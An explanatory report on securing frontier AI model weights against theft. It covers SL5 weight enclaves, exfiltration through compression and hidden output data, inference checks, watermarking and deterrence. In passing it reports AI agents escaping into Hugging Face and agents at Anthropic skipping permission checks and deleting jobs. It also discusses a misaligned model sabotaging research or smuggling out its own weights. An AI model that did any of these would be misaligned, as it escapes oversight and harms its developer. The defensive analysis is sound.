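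OpenAI changed some requirements before it finished rewriting its safety rules. It began requiring a new form of monitoring for its most capable training runs, which uses roughly 20% more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said that requirements for safe development "vary with the level of risk that we see", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The other two companies follow the same principle. However, the monitoring mainly guards against the model's own behaviour, so a company could monitor its agents closely and still lose the weights to a spy.

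### Exceptions based on what rivals do

All three companies allow for what competitors do. Google DeepMind can accept less than its recommended level if its security matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI can adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk does not rise. Anthropic's stronger promises depend on how far ahead it is and on what its competitors have done.

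Such exceptions make sense. If three companies have equally capable models and one protects its weights badly, a thief will target that company, and extra spending by the other two prevents little harm. But suppose all three should be at level 3 and one is only at 2+. The other two can now justify 2+ by pointing to the first. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but all three models end up easier to steal than they would be at level 3, and no company has a reason to improve first.

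Stelling, Murray and colleagues warn of this kind of collective weakening in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores measure commitments on paper and predate the 2026 revisions, so they do not show how well anyone protects weights today. But they also found that companies often keep discretion over important decisions, and this is still true of Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's newer frameworks.

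### One file, several capabilities

Companies set thresholds for each capability separately, but anyone who steals a model's weights gets all of its capabilities. Suppose a model crosses Google DeepMind's thresholds for manipulation, weapons uplift and accelerated AI research. The first two call for level 2+ security and the third for level 3. The developer cannot protect the research ability more strongly than the others, because all three depend on the same weights. Every copy of the weights therefore needs level 3, including copies on servers used only to answer schoolchildren's history questions.

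Suppose the developer removes the model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens. This makes the model safer, but the file still needs level 3 because of the model's research ability. Removing the research ability instead would lower the required level to 2+, but that ability probably depends on the programming and reasoning skills that customers pay for.

A model's weights file needs the highest security level that any of the model's capabilities requires, just as the highest impact rating applies under NIST's method. Tailoring security by capability therefore means tailoring it by model. This helps a developer decide that an old, weak model needs less protection than its newest one, but it can't reduce the protection a powerful model needs.

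Restrictions on customers can differ between products that share the same weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 has classifiers that block more requests, while Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions and is available only by invitation. A customer of Fable 5 can't easily use all of its cyber abilities, but someone who steals its weights has also stolen Mythos 5. The servers that run Fable 5 therefore need as much protection as those that run Mythos 5.

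A developer could reduce the number of sensitive copies by training a smaller model for the public and keeping the powerful one on a few well-guarded machines. But the smaller model's rating should depend on what a thief could make it do, because further training may restore abilities that the developer has suppressed.

Meeting the strictest requirement set by any single capability may also not be enough. Different capabilities attract different thieves, so a model with several may face more attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success and each capability attracts two independent attempts a year. A model with one capability has about a 10% chance of being stolen in a year. With three capabilities and six attempts, the chance rises to about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶), and a successful thief gets all three capabilities. To keep the risk at 10%, the developer would need stronger security than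 any one capability would require on its own.

The rule also depends on finding the model's most dangerous capability. If the developer tests for three capabilities and misses a fourth that requires level 4, it will under-protect the weights. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. A generic programme has the advantage that it can apply strong protection to all valuable models without waiting for a test to reveal a dangerous capability.

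### Where the companies stand

In early December 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below RAND's third security level. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. If the rating is right, the companies can probably stop most criminals, but not a determined intelligence service.

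The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, as saying that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Rosen added that stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks and limiting employees' access, which could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said in the same article that the labs "could do a lot more" and that the government should require it.

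The Greek news site Newsit reported both companies' replies. Anthropic accepted that it needs to invest more to counter advanced state threats. It considers protecting the strongest models a matter of national security that requires companies and government to cooperate. OpenAI said that the security of its models is one of its main priorities and that it has many layers of protection, some of which use AI. Neither company disputed the rating in the replies Newsit reported.

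Two anonymous sources are weak evidence for a precise score, especially on a scale as loosely defined as RAND's. Anthropic's rating does fit what the company has published. RAND counts senior researchers among the attackers that SL3 should stop, while ASL-3 does not cover sophisticated insiders, so a company that fully met ASL-3 could fall just short of SL3. OpenAI's rating can't be checked in the same way because there is no comparable public statement.

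The companies may also have to improve their security just to stay at the same level. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company expects theft to become more tempting as it closes other routes to its models' abilities, for example by checking customers more strictly. It is also adding computing power from providers with uneven security, which gives attackers more places to try. Testing what a model can do would not reveal either trend.

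### Models in use before release

A developer's most capable model is often one that the public can't use yet. In August 2026, Anthropic revealed that it had an internal model more capable than Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). A thief would probably prefer such a model to anything on sale, and stealing it would give the longest head start.

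It is less clear whether internal models are easier to steal. They have no customers, so the developer can keep fewer copies in fewer places. But researchers need to experiment with them, often with fewer restrictions than customers face, and the machines and software around them change constantly.

The known incidents mostly involve poor monitoring. The OpenAI model that escaped during the Hugging Face incident was unreleased, and OpenAI was not monitoring it, according to The Next Web. At Anthropic, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led it to start further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that staff discovered this only because of the deletions, since no monitoring covered the agents. Nobody stole weights in either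 case, but a spy among the staff would value a sensitive cluster where activity leaves no record.

Company frameworks cover internal models unevenly. Google DeepMind applies its security levels, which guard against theft, to further development as well as release. But it promises a full capability assessment only before a model's first external deployment, with some exceptions for small trials. A model also reaches the company's threshold for accelerated research only after its use has sped up AI progress, and by then staff may have used it for months at a lower security level. Anthropic has to publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days if it determines that the model poses significantly greater misalignment or research risks than those it has already analysed. The analysis helps outsiders understand the risk, but it doesn't protect the weights in the meantime.

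Security also takes longer to build than a capability test takes to run. RAND (2024) estimated that developers could put its most urgent measures in place within a year. Suppose a developer needs nine months to move a cluster from level 2+ to level 3, and three months to train a model. If it waits until a test finds a dangerous capability in the finished model, it will have level 3 security nine months too late. To be ready when training ends, it has to start the upgrade six months before training begins, and earlier still to protect the copies saved during training.

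The developer therefore has to set the level by forecasting what its next model will be able to do. Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels to give itself some warning, and says it applies some mitigations before a model reaches a critical level (Google DeepMind, 2025). A simpler rule would be to secure each training cluster for the most dangerous model the developer expects to train there. This would sometimes waste money on a model that turned out weaker than expected, but the developer could use the same protections for the next one.

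## Controls designed for weights

Some protections take years to build, so developers must order them before a dangerous capability appears in testing. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025, is trying to identify these protections early. In March 2026 it issued version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which aims at RAND's top security level. The Task Force wants frontier labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach that level within six months of deciding to.

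A core team wrote the draft with about 100 technical contributors, including security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data-centre operators. The Task Force thanks OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head, among others, but notes that they may not endorse everything in the draft.

### The attacker and the lab

The draft is designed to defend against RAND's OC5 attacker, a state's top-priority operation with about 1,000 people and a budget of up to $1 billion. It keeps RAND's cautious wording about how much protection SL5 provides.

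The design is also meant for a lab that is close to automating AI research. The Task Force argues that such a lab would increasingly get more value from its model's internal research than from customers' fees. This allows much stricter isolation, because a lab can do its own research on a network with no outside connections but can't run a public chatbot on one. The design therefore suits an unreleased model much better than one on sale. If the lab also sold access to the same model, it would need copies on less isolated machines, and a thief would target those copies.

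The Task Force cites two forecasts. OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, and Anthropic's chief executive wrote in a January 2026 essay that AI might be one or two years from building its own successor. If either forecast is right, the first model that needs SL5 could be built before the protections are ready.

### Established practice and new controls

The standard is an overlay on SP 800-53 and covers only measures with long lead times. Later versions will add the rest, mostly from the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information. Most of the current draft also comes from existing high-security practice, and the additions for AI are fairly few:

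| Part | From existing high-security practice | New or adapted for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Network | No outside connections; two encryption devices from different suppliers on links between sites | Weight enclaves; a physical limit on outgoing data |
| Buildings | Windowless, shielded rooms with double-door entry, as US intelligence agencies use | Extra shielding around the racks that run protected models |
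| Chips | Signed code; keys in protected hardware | AI chips that can refuse access to the computer hosting them; encrypted links between chips |
| Staff | Background checks, monitoring, two-person rules | Five private clearance levels based on access to models |
| Supplies | Supplier inventories, counterfeit checks, physical inspection | Screening of incoming data for content meant to corrupt a model |

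The staff controls copy government clearances as far as a private company can. Employees fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the company checks it against sources it can lawfully use. It repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, where it also interviews the employee and referees. A recruited spy may still have a clean record in every source open to a private employer. The Task Force doubts that these controls are enough against a state and lists government involvement as an open question.

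For hardware suppliers, the draft mostly refers labs to existing NIST guidance, but its data screening requirements are new. Someone could plant text in training data that gives the model a hidden flaw, so the lab must hold all outside data in a separate area until it passes automated checks, with people reviewing what the checks flag. The Task Force requires this screening and investment in better methods, though it concedes that the best available detection is insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

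The overlay format also shows how a threat-specific programme can use a generic catalogue. NIST's "Prevent Exfiltration" control requires an organisation to prevent data theft and test for it, with suggested techniques such as monitoring traffic. A company could comply by using software that looks for suspicious transfers. The Task Force assumes that an OC5 attacker will get past such software, so it adds a hardware limit on how much data can leave.

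### Weight enclaves

A weight enclave is an isolated group of machines inside the lab's isolated network, and only these machines may hold the protected weights. Each enclave occupies a single site. All work that needs the weights happens there, including training, running the model, and interpretability research, which studies a model's internal computations. The machines run only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed.

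Researchers outside the enclave send requests to it over the network and receive results. AI agents also run their experiments outside the enclave, in confined environments where they can try out code that no person has fully reviewed. Two people must approve operations on the weights, and one of them must hold the highest clearance. A recruited spy among the 200 researchers in the earlier example would have to get malicious code through testing and signing, or persuade a second person to approve an export.

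### How long a copy takes to leave

An enclave has to let results out, and a channel that carries results can also carry pieces of the weights. The hardware limit restricts this theft without having to recognise it. The shortest time in which a thief could send out a full copy is

T = 8S/(cB)

where S is the size of the file in bytes, c is the factor by which the thief has compressed it, and B is the limit in bits per second. The 8 converts bytes to bits. For the two-terabyte file in earlier examples, the results are:

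| Limit on outgoing data | No compression | 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 12 days |
| 16 kilobits per second | 32 years | 2 years |

These times assume that the thief uses the entire channel. Legitimate results would take up part of it, and a thief who crowded them out would probably be noticed. But B has to be the total for all enclaves. If ten enclaves each hold a copy of the weights and each may send a megabit per second, a thief who controls all ten can take a different tenth from each and steal the uncompressed weights in under 19 days.

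The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets no value for B. It tells labs to choose a limit that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", and lists the specific thresholds as an open question. Sixteen kilobits per second is about 330 English words a second, or 29 million a day. Split among 200 researchers, that is over 140,000 words each, more than anyone could read, but 10,000 AI agents would get fewer than 3,000 words each, which is little for agents that write code all day.

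To save bandwidth, the Task Force suggests that the enclave could remove the model's working notes from its answers or summarise results before sending them. The protected model could also write only an experiment's plan and leave the details to a less capable model outside. All this depends on the weights being much larger than the results the lab needs to get out. The Task Force accepts that a lab for which this isn't true will need other controls.

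### How far compression shortens the theft

The largest uncertainty in the formula may be c. Engineers usually compress a model so that it runs quickly while compressed. A thief can compress it further, accepting a file that works badly at first and repairing it later with more training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much further in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, using two small open-weight models. They measured the damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

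| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

The smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per weight. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though it is closer to 14-fold. At that size, the best existing method they compared it with did no better than guessing. The repair took a billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text, about 0.01% of the model's original training data.

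The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at only 11-fold compression. It also received a twentieth as much repair training, which may explain the difference, but the experiment can't confirm this. The evidence is weaker still for the paper's most alarming figure, 160-fold compression of a model with 70 billion weights, because that figure is based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and nobody tested what the compressed model could do.

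Defenders can therefore reasonably plan for sixteen-fold compression, but it has not been established for frontier models, which are probably more than a hundred times larger than either test model. A compressed model that loses little accuracy on a multiple-choice test could also lose more on long tasks, where errors accumulate. The value of c depends on the precision of the original weights. If the lab already stores its weights at four bits each, reducing them to one bit makes the file only four times smaller.

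### Theft through a public service

Brown and colleagues also estimated how long it would take to steal a model from a public service. They assumed that an intruder already controls the servers and hides pieces of the weights in answers sent to accounts it also controls. Their hypothetical model has 1.8 trillion weights and takes up 3.6 terabytes. At the top of their ranges, the intruder has 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of each answer to carry the weights.

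By these figures, if each account receives ten pages of text a day, stealing the weights would take about 16 years without compression and 188 days with 32-fold compression. If each account also receives one image a day, stealing the compressed weights would take less than four days. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model's servers physically separate from those that produce images and sound, so that only text leaves the machines that hold the weights.

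The estimate also assumes a 0.1% chance of detection each day, however active the thief is. At that rate, compression raises the chance of completing the text-only theft from about 1 in 400 to 83%. If the daily chance of detection were 1%, the 83% would fall to about 15%, so better monitoring could undo much of the thief's gain from compression. The estimate also uses stronger compression than the experiments tested, and even at 28-fold compression the small model lost eight points.

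A simple cap on total traffic would not protect the model weights in a public service with 100 million users. If each user receives ten pages a day, the service sends out about three terabytes of text daily, which is more than the size of a two-terabyte model. This supports the Task Force's decision to design its enclaves for internal use.

Brown and colleagues tried three defences that alter the weights. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10% harder to compress, which would add about a day to a 12-day theft. They also tested an earlier proposal to rearrange the weights regularly without changing the model's behaviour, so that fragments taken at different times would not fit together. They found a way around this that took little compute for one layer of a small model, although recovering the whole model looked much harder. They preferred watermarks, which help trace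 a stolen copy but don't prevent the theft.

### Checking answers for hidden data

A lab can also check whether its model wrote the answers that leave its servers. To write each token, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one using random numbers, which come from a starting value called a seed. If the lab records the seed, a second machine with the same model can repeat the process and should pick the same tokens. An intruder who changes tokens to carry hidden data will cause mismatches.

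The match isn't perfect, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group their calculations. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) found that about 2% of tokens could have been different without any tampering. An intruder can still hide data in these tokens, at about one bit for each choice between two options, but can hide little in the rest.

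The researchers tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from a collection of real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. They calculated the most information that any thief could hide in answers the checker would accept, rather than simulating a particular thief. For the largest model, this was less than 0.5% of what the text could otherwise carry, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. If a service sends out a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

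That comparison assumes a thief who could otherwise fill every answer with weights. The thief in Brown and colleagues' estimate could use at most a tenth of the output, so the improvement would be closer to 20-fold. This would still lengthen the compressed, text-only theft from 188 days to about ten years. The figure is rough because the two studies measure hidden information differently.

The computing needed for these checks looks manageable. Checking a finished answer takes much less computing than writing it, because the model can process all the tokens at once, and the lab can check a random sample if the intruder can't predict which answers it will choose. False alarms may be a bigger problem. Rinberg and colleagues give a false-alarm rate below 1% in their summary but 0.01% in their introduction. In a million honest tokens, the first rate would allow up to 10,000 false alarms and the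 second about 100.

The method also depends on keeping the intruder out of the checking machine, its code and its logs. An intelligence service that has taken over the servers running the model may well try to take over the checker too. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping the checker almost entirely isolated, which is easier than isolating the main servers because the checker doesn't have to answer customers quickly. They don't cover physical theft or data leaks through timing or power use, and they didn't test whether a thief could write prompts that produce unusually many close calls.

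### Protecting weights inside the chip

The enclave keeps outsiders away from the machines, but someone who takes control of a machine inside it might still read the weights while the model runs. Confidential computing reduces this risk by running the work in a sealed-off part of the hardware that other software on the machine can't read. Before the lab sends the weights, the hardware gives cryptographic proof of which code it is running. *AI Security Priorities* reports that Microsoft and OpenAI are working on such systems for running models, as are Amazon and Anthropic. Training has received less attention, although it involves equally sensitive files.

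The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI calculations, to protect their own memory even if an attacker controls the host computer each is attached to. Current products fall short of this. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend partly on a protected area in the host's main processor, so a flaw there could expose the weights.

Commercial products also exclude physical attacks from their threat models. An OC5 attacker could bribe a technician to open a machine or tamper with chips before delivery, although excluding such attacks may be reasonable for a bank that rents servers. The Task Force therefore wants tamper protection for the parts of the chip that handle unencrypted weights, possibly including a mechanism that erases the weights when someone interferes with the chip. It also wants manufacturers to guard against tampering during design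 and production, because a hidden flaw built into the chip could let an attacker bypass every other control.

Signed code leaves another gap, because a compromised host could combine approved operations in an order that leaks data, even if each operation is harmless on its own. The chip could reject any sequence the lab has not approved, or run only larger blocks of operations that the lab has checked as a whole. The Task Force doesn't know whether either approach will be practical for training and research.

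Labs can't add these features to finished chips, so they have to persuade manufacturers years in advance to build them in. The Task Force lists as an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time.

A more ambitious proposal is the secure weight module, a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the calculations on them. It would have no general-purpose software and would accept only a few commands, leaving an attacker far less to exploit. Existing devices protect cryptographic keys in a similar way, but a weight module would need to contain something close to a full AI accelerator. *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop tamper resistance against states. If that work had begun on publication, it would finish between early 2028 and mid-2030, and the complete module is probably several years from production.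 Even a perfect module would not prevent distillation, because it has to release the model's answers.

### What isolation would cost research

The controls most visibly hinder training across several sites. Enclaves can't connect directly to one another over a network, so any transfer above the bandwidth limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Machines that train a model together ordinarily exchange updates every few seconds, and a full set can be as large as the weights. At a megabit per second, one exchange for a two-terabyte model would take 185 days. A van could deliver it in a day, which is still too slow for ordinary training.

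The Task Force speculates that some forms of training could work with one delivery a day. Otherwise, a lab would have to train each protected model at a single site. The Task Force is also unsure whether long-distance links can be secured against a state, even with two encryption devices in series, and asks for evidence on both points. The drives also create a risk, because each holds a complete set of data and somebody has to carry it out of the building. A thief would still need the key, so protecting the key would matter as much as guarding the drives in transit.

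Daily research would also slow down. Suppose a researcher collects 100 gigabytes of measurements of the model's internal calculations. Moving the data out of the enclave at one megabit per second would take more than nine days, so the researcher would have to analyze it inside, where each new program needs testing and signing. A researcher who normally tries 20 small changes in an afternoon might manage only a few.

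The rules on entering buildings may be harder to work under. Staff may use the SL5 network only from secure rooms, and only people with the highest clearance may enter those rooms unescorted. The Task Force describes that clearance as intended for custodians of the weights. Taken literally, the draft would require each of the 200 researchers either to qualify as a custodian or to work with an escort all day. If most of them qualified, the highest clearance would no longer be limited to a small group. A later version will probably have to distinguish rooms that contain weights from rooms where people only use the model.

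Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, argues in his early 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that security burdens a company more by slowing its work than by requiring staff or equipment. A company could not sustain a measure that halved its speed of research or drove its researchers to a competitor. The halving is an illustration, but the competitive pressure is real when rivals are only a few months behind.

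The Task Force responds by making SL5 an option that a lab can activate when it needs to. The lab can then avoid years of unnecessary restrictions but still has to pay for the buildings and chips in advance. The approach also depends on the lab switching in time, when its model is most valuable and it has the most to lose by slowing down.

### When the model is the insider

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also identifies the risk that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, might sabotage research or try to copy its own weights out of the enclave. The Task Force calls this a distinct form of insider threat, but version 0.1 includes no measures specific to it. The Task Force says that defences against states overlap substantially with those needed against such a model, and that later versions will probably address the threat more directly.

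Some controls against weight theft also work against the model itself. The bandwidth limit applies whoever is sending the data. Shielded racks would also help if a model learned to send signals by varying the machine's electromagnetic emissions, a possibility the Task Force mentions. Background checks and locked doors don't carry over, because they are meant for people and the model is in the enclave by design.

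A model that does research can also influence the outside legitimately, through the experiments it designs and the code it writes for them. It could put a subtle flaw in that code without moving any weights. Checking its answers against the recorded seed would not reveal the flaw, because the model did write those answers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, leaving this threat to a later version looks like a serious omission, especially in a standard meant for labs that automate their research.

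The Task Force also doesn't know how companies should vet foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, or how much they can monitor employees in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois. It hasn't decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. Under the current draft, the lab's own security chief certifies its secure rooms, and the Task Force asks whether this offers meaningful assurance compared with government approval.

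### Whether a determined state can be kept out

Brundage describes two kinds of "security doomers", people who think all this effort is futile. One kind believes nobody can protect AI systems from a sophisticated state. The other believes protection is possible but would slow research so much that it would defeat its own purpose.

Chinese hackers stole millions of security-clearance applications from the US government's personnel office. Iran tried hard to protect its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, but the United States and Israel still sabotaged it with the Stuxnet malware, in an operation that reportedly cost about $1 billion. RAND uses the same figure as the maximum budget for OC5, its highest category of attacker.

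Brundage replies that a lab doesn't have to protect everything. He would give up on guarding most algorithmic secrets and concentrate on weights, which are large and need to be handled directly by only a few people. He thinks suitable hardware and software could make stealing the weights much more expensive than recreating the model. He would reserve this protection for the few models that need it. Governments and companies would share the cost of developing it, starting with confidential computing and openly available designs for secure access.

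His examples of success are less convincing. He points out that nuclear weapons have stayed secure while remaining ready for use, and that companies routinely protect cryptographic keys worth billions of dollars. But warheads can't be copied the way weights can, and keys are much easier to use safely.

A bandwidth limit makes it much harder to steal terabytes of weights from an enclave, but does almost nothing to stop someone from bringing in a small program, as the saboteurs did at Natanz. The Natanz case therefore supports the pessimists less than it seems to. The SL5 design is more promising against weight theft than against sabotage, although the Task Force wants to prevent both.

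The stronger doomer argument is that a state would avoid the limited channel. It could recruit two of the people who approve exports, intercept a drive and its key, or tamper with the chips before they reach the building. The Task Force's controls for each of these routes depend on private vetting that it considers limited and on chips that don't yet meet its requirements. No formula gives the time such an attack would take. RAND's experts were divided over whether any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, and a first draft that no lab has built and tested can't settle the question.

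Defence still has some value. A lab with no egress limit could lose a two-terabyte model to a remote intruder in an afternoon. If a low limit prevents this, a state may have to place people near the machines or corrupt a supplier, which takes longer, puts its agents at risk and gives the lab more chances to notice. States with fewer resources might not be able to do either.

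## Whether theft of weights can be deterred

Controls that make theft harder may also deter attackers who expect to fail or to spend more than the model is worth. This is deterrence by denial. Deterrence by punishment relies on later consequences, such as prison or sanctions, and could discourage even an attacker who would probably succeed. If punishment worked well against states, developers could do without some of the most expensive controls.

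### When a theft is worth attempting

An attacker who weighs costs against benefits holds back if the expected penalty exceeds the expected gain:

d × a × P > s × G − C

On the left, d is the chance that someone detects the attempt, a is the chance that investigators then identify the culprit (attribution), and P is the penalty. On the right, s is the chance of success, G is what the weights are worth to the thief, and C is the cost of trying. Stronger defences lower s and raise C.

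The figures below are invented to show how the condition works. Every penalty, including prison, is expressed in money and assumed to be the same whether or not the theft succeeds.

| | Criminal group | Employee | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the weights to the thief | $20 million | $2 million | $5 billion |
| Chance of success | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Cost of the attempt | $1 million | Almost nothing | $10 million |
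| **Expected gain** | $3 million | $1 million | $1.49 billion |
| Chance of detection | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Chance of attribution | 20% | 90% | 50% |
| Penalty | $10 million | $5 million | $500 million |
| **Expected penalty** | $1 million | $1.8 million | $75 million |
| Does the attacker hold back? | No | Yes | No |

The criminal group attacks because investigators can rarely identify it. Better defences could deter it. If they cut its chance of success from 20% to 5%, its expected gain falls to zero.

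The employee is deterred mainly because the lab knows who has access. That deterrence depends on good monitoring. If the chance of detection halves to 20%, the expected penalty falls to $900,000 and the theft becomes worthwhile.

To deter the state by punishment alone, its victims would need to threaten a penalty of about $10 billion. Denial could also work, but only if the defences cut the chance of a successful theft below 1.7%. Some of RAND's experts thought this impossible against a top-priority operation.

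Real attackers act on their own estimate of the chances, so a secret alarm doesn't deter those who don't know about it. Criminologists also generally find that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the sentence, although the two count equally in the formula. Some thieves aren't motivated by money, and an employee who thinks the public has a right to the model may be willing to go to prison for releasing it.

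### Why copying weakens punishment

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may never detect the theft, and the thief may never reveal it by using the copy. Someone who steals a chip design eventually has to make a chip, which the owner can buy and take apart, but an intelligence agency can run a stolen model on its own servers for years without showing anyone the results. A company that sells access to a stolen model takes a bigger risk, because the original developer can compare the two models' answers. But similar answers could also come from distillation, so they wouldn't prove that anyone stole the weights.

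Punishment also leaves the thief with the gain, since a state under sanctions still has the weights.

Governments also tolerate much spying, partly because they do it themselves, and when they respond, they often punish individuals. In January 2025 the United States sanctioned a Shanghai hacker linked to China's Ministry of State Security over an intrusion at the US Treasury, along with a Sichuan company involved in attacks on American telecoms firms, according to Hoy's *EE.UU sanciona a ciberactores vinculados a China*. It also offered up to $10 million for information identifying people who attack critical infrastructure on behalf of a foreign government. Such measures do very little harm to the Chinese state. The group that read the US Commerce Secretary's email in 2023 had links to attacks disclosed as early as 2010, so more than a decade of public exposure had not stopped it.

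### Tracing a stolen copy

Investigators who seize nuclear material can often work out where it came from. Different reactors produce plutonium with different mixes of isotopes, and the build-up of americium, a decay product, shows roughly when the plutonium was last purified. If these measurements match records from a known site, investigators have a likely origin. A thief could remove some of this evidence by purifying the material again, but would find the mix of isotopes much harder to disguise.

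Ordinary copies of a weight file are identical, so they carry no such history. A developer can add one with a forensic watermark, a set of small changes to many of the weights that together encode a message, which can be different for each copy.

Brown and colleagues tested a watermark with room for 128 bits, enough to record when and where the developer made the copy. Hiding it in one layer of a model took a tenth of a second on a single chip. After they trained the model on a further 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the bits were wrong, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message.

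This is a promising result for a very cheap measure, but the test was mild. The paper's own method for repairing a compressed model used a billion tokens, about 800 times as many as the test. The paper does not test deliberate removal, which any thief who had read it would attempt. Compressing the weights to around one bit each, as a thief might to speed up the copying, could also erase the small changes that carry the message.

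A watermark helps only if the developer can examine the stolen file. That is realistic when somebody posts the weights online, as happened with Mistral's watermarked model, but not when an intelligence agency keeps them to itself.

Even then, the developer learns which copy the thief took but not who took it. Nuclear tracing also leads back to the source, but the source of nuclear material may share the blame, whereas the source of stolen weights is the victim. A government has a strong reason not to supply material for a terrorist's bomb if it fears investigators would trace the bomb to its reactors. When weights are stolen, the watermark might point to a copy made in one data centre on 3 March, but the developer would still have to search the access logs for the thief. The logs could expose an employee or a customer who used their own account, but they would be much less useful for identifying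 a state that broke in using someone else's account.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The best-known prosecution for AI theft concerns know-how rather than weights. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, Ding, a Google software engineer, uploaded confidential files to his personal cloud account for almost a year from May 2022. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. Meanwhile, he discussed a senior job at one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said he had an intern use his Google badge while Ding was in China, to make it look as if he was at the office. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before leaving Google.

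In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The local US Attorney, Craig Missakian, said the jury had sent "a clear message" that such theft "will not go unpunished", according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026).

The message became less clear in August, when Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, which carried up to 15 years each, compared with 10 for each trade-secret count. The espionage counts required proof that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria found the evidence insufficient, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day short of a year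 in prison. He thought the standard range of zero to six months was too lenient for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports.

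The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

An employee considering a similar theft could conclude from this case that investigators can identify an insider, since the copies sat in an account under Ding's own name, but that the prison term was short for a theft that lasted most of a year. If the employee in the table now puts the total penalty at $1.5 million, including a ruined career, the expected penalty falls to $540,000 and no longer exceeds the expected gain. A court might well punish the theft of frontier weights more severely, and nobody knows how many other engineers the prosecution has discouraged. The espionage ruling still shows how hard it is to prove a thief's link to a government when that link runs through a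 start-up.

On 19 October the US State Department went on to sanction the alleged beneficiaries: Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three affiliated companies. It acted under a law against stealing American trade secrets, which had been used only once before and never against Chinese entities, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). The first use, in February, was against a Russian broker that had bought secret software flaws from a manager at a US defence contractor. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan and said it was trying to get the sanctions lifted, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The sanctions may lead other investors to ask founders where their technology came from, which would make it harder to build a business on stolen know-how.

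### Sanctions over distillation

The United States has been much slower to punish Chinese companies for distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs. The dispute is a useful test of whether the government carries out its threats, even though distillation doesn't involve stealing weights.

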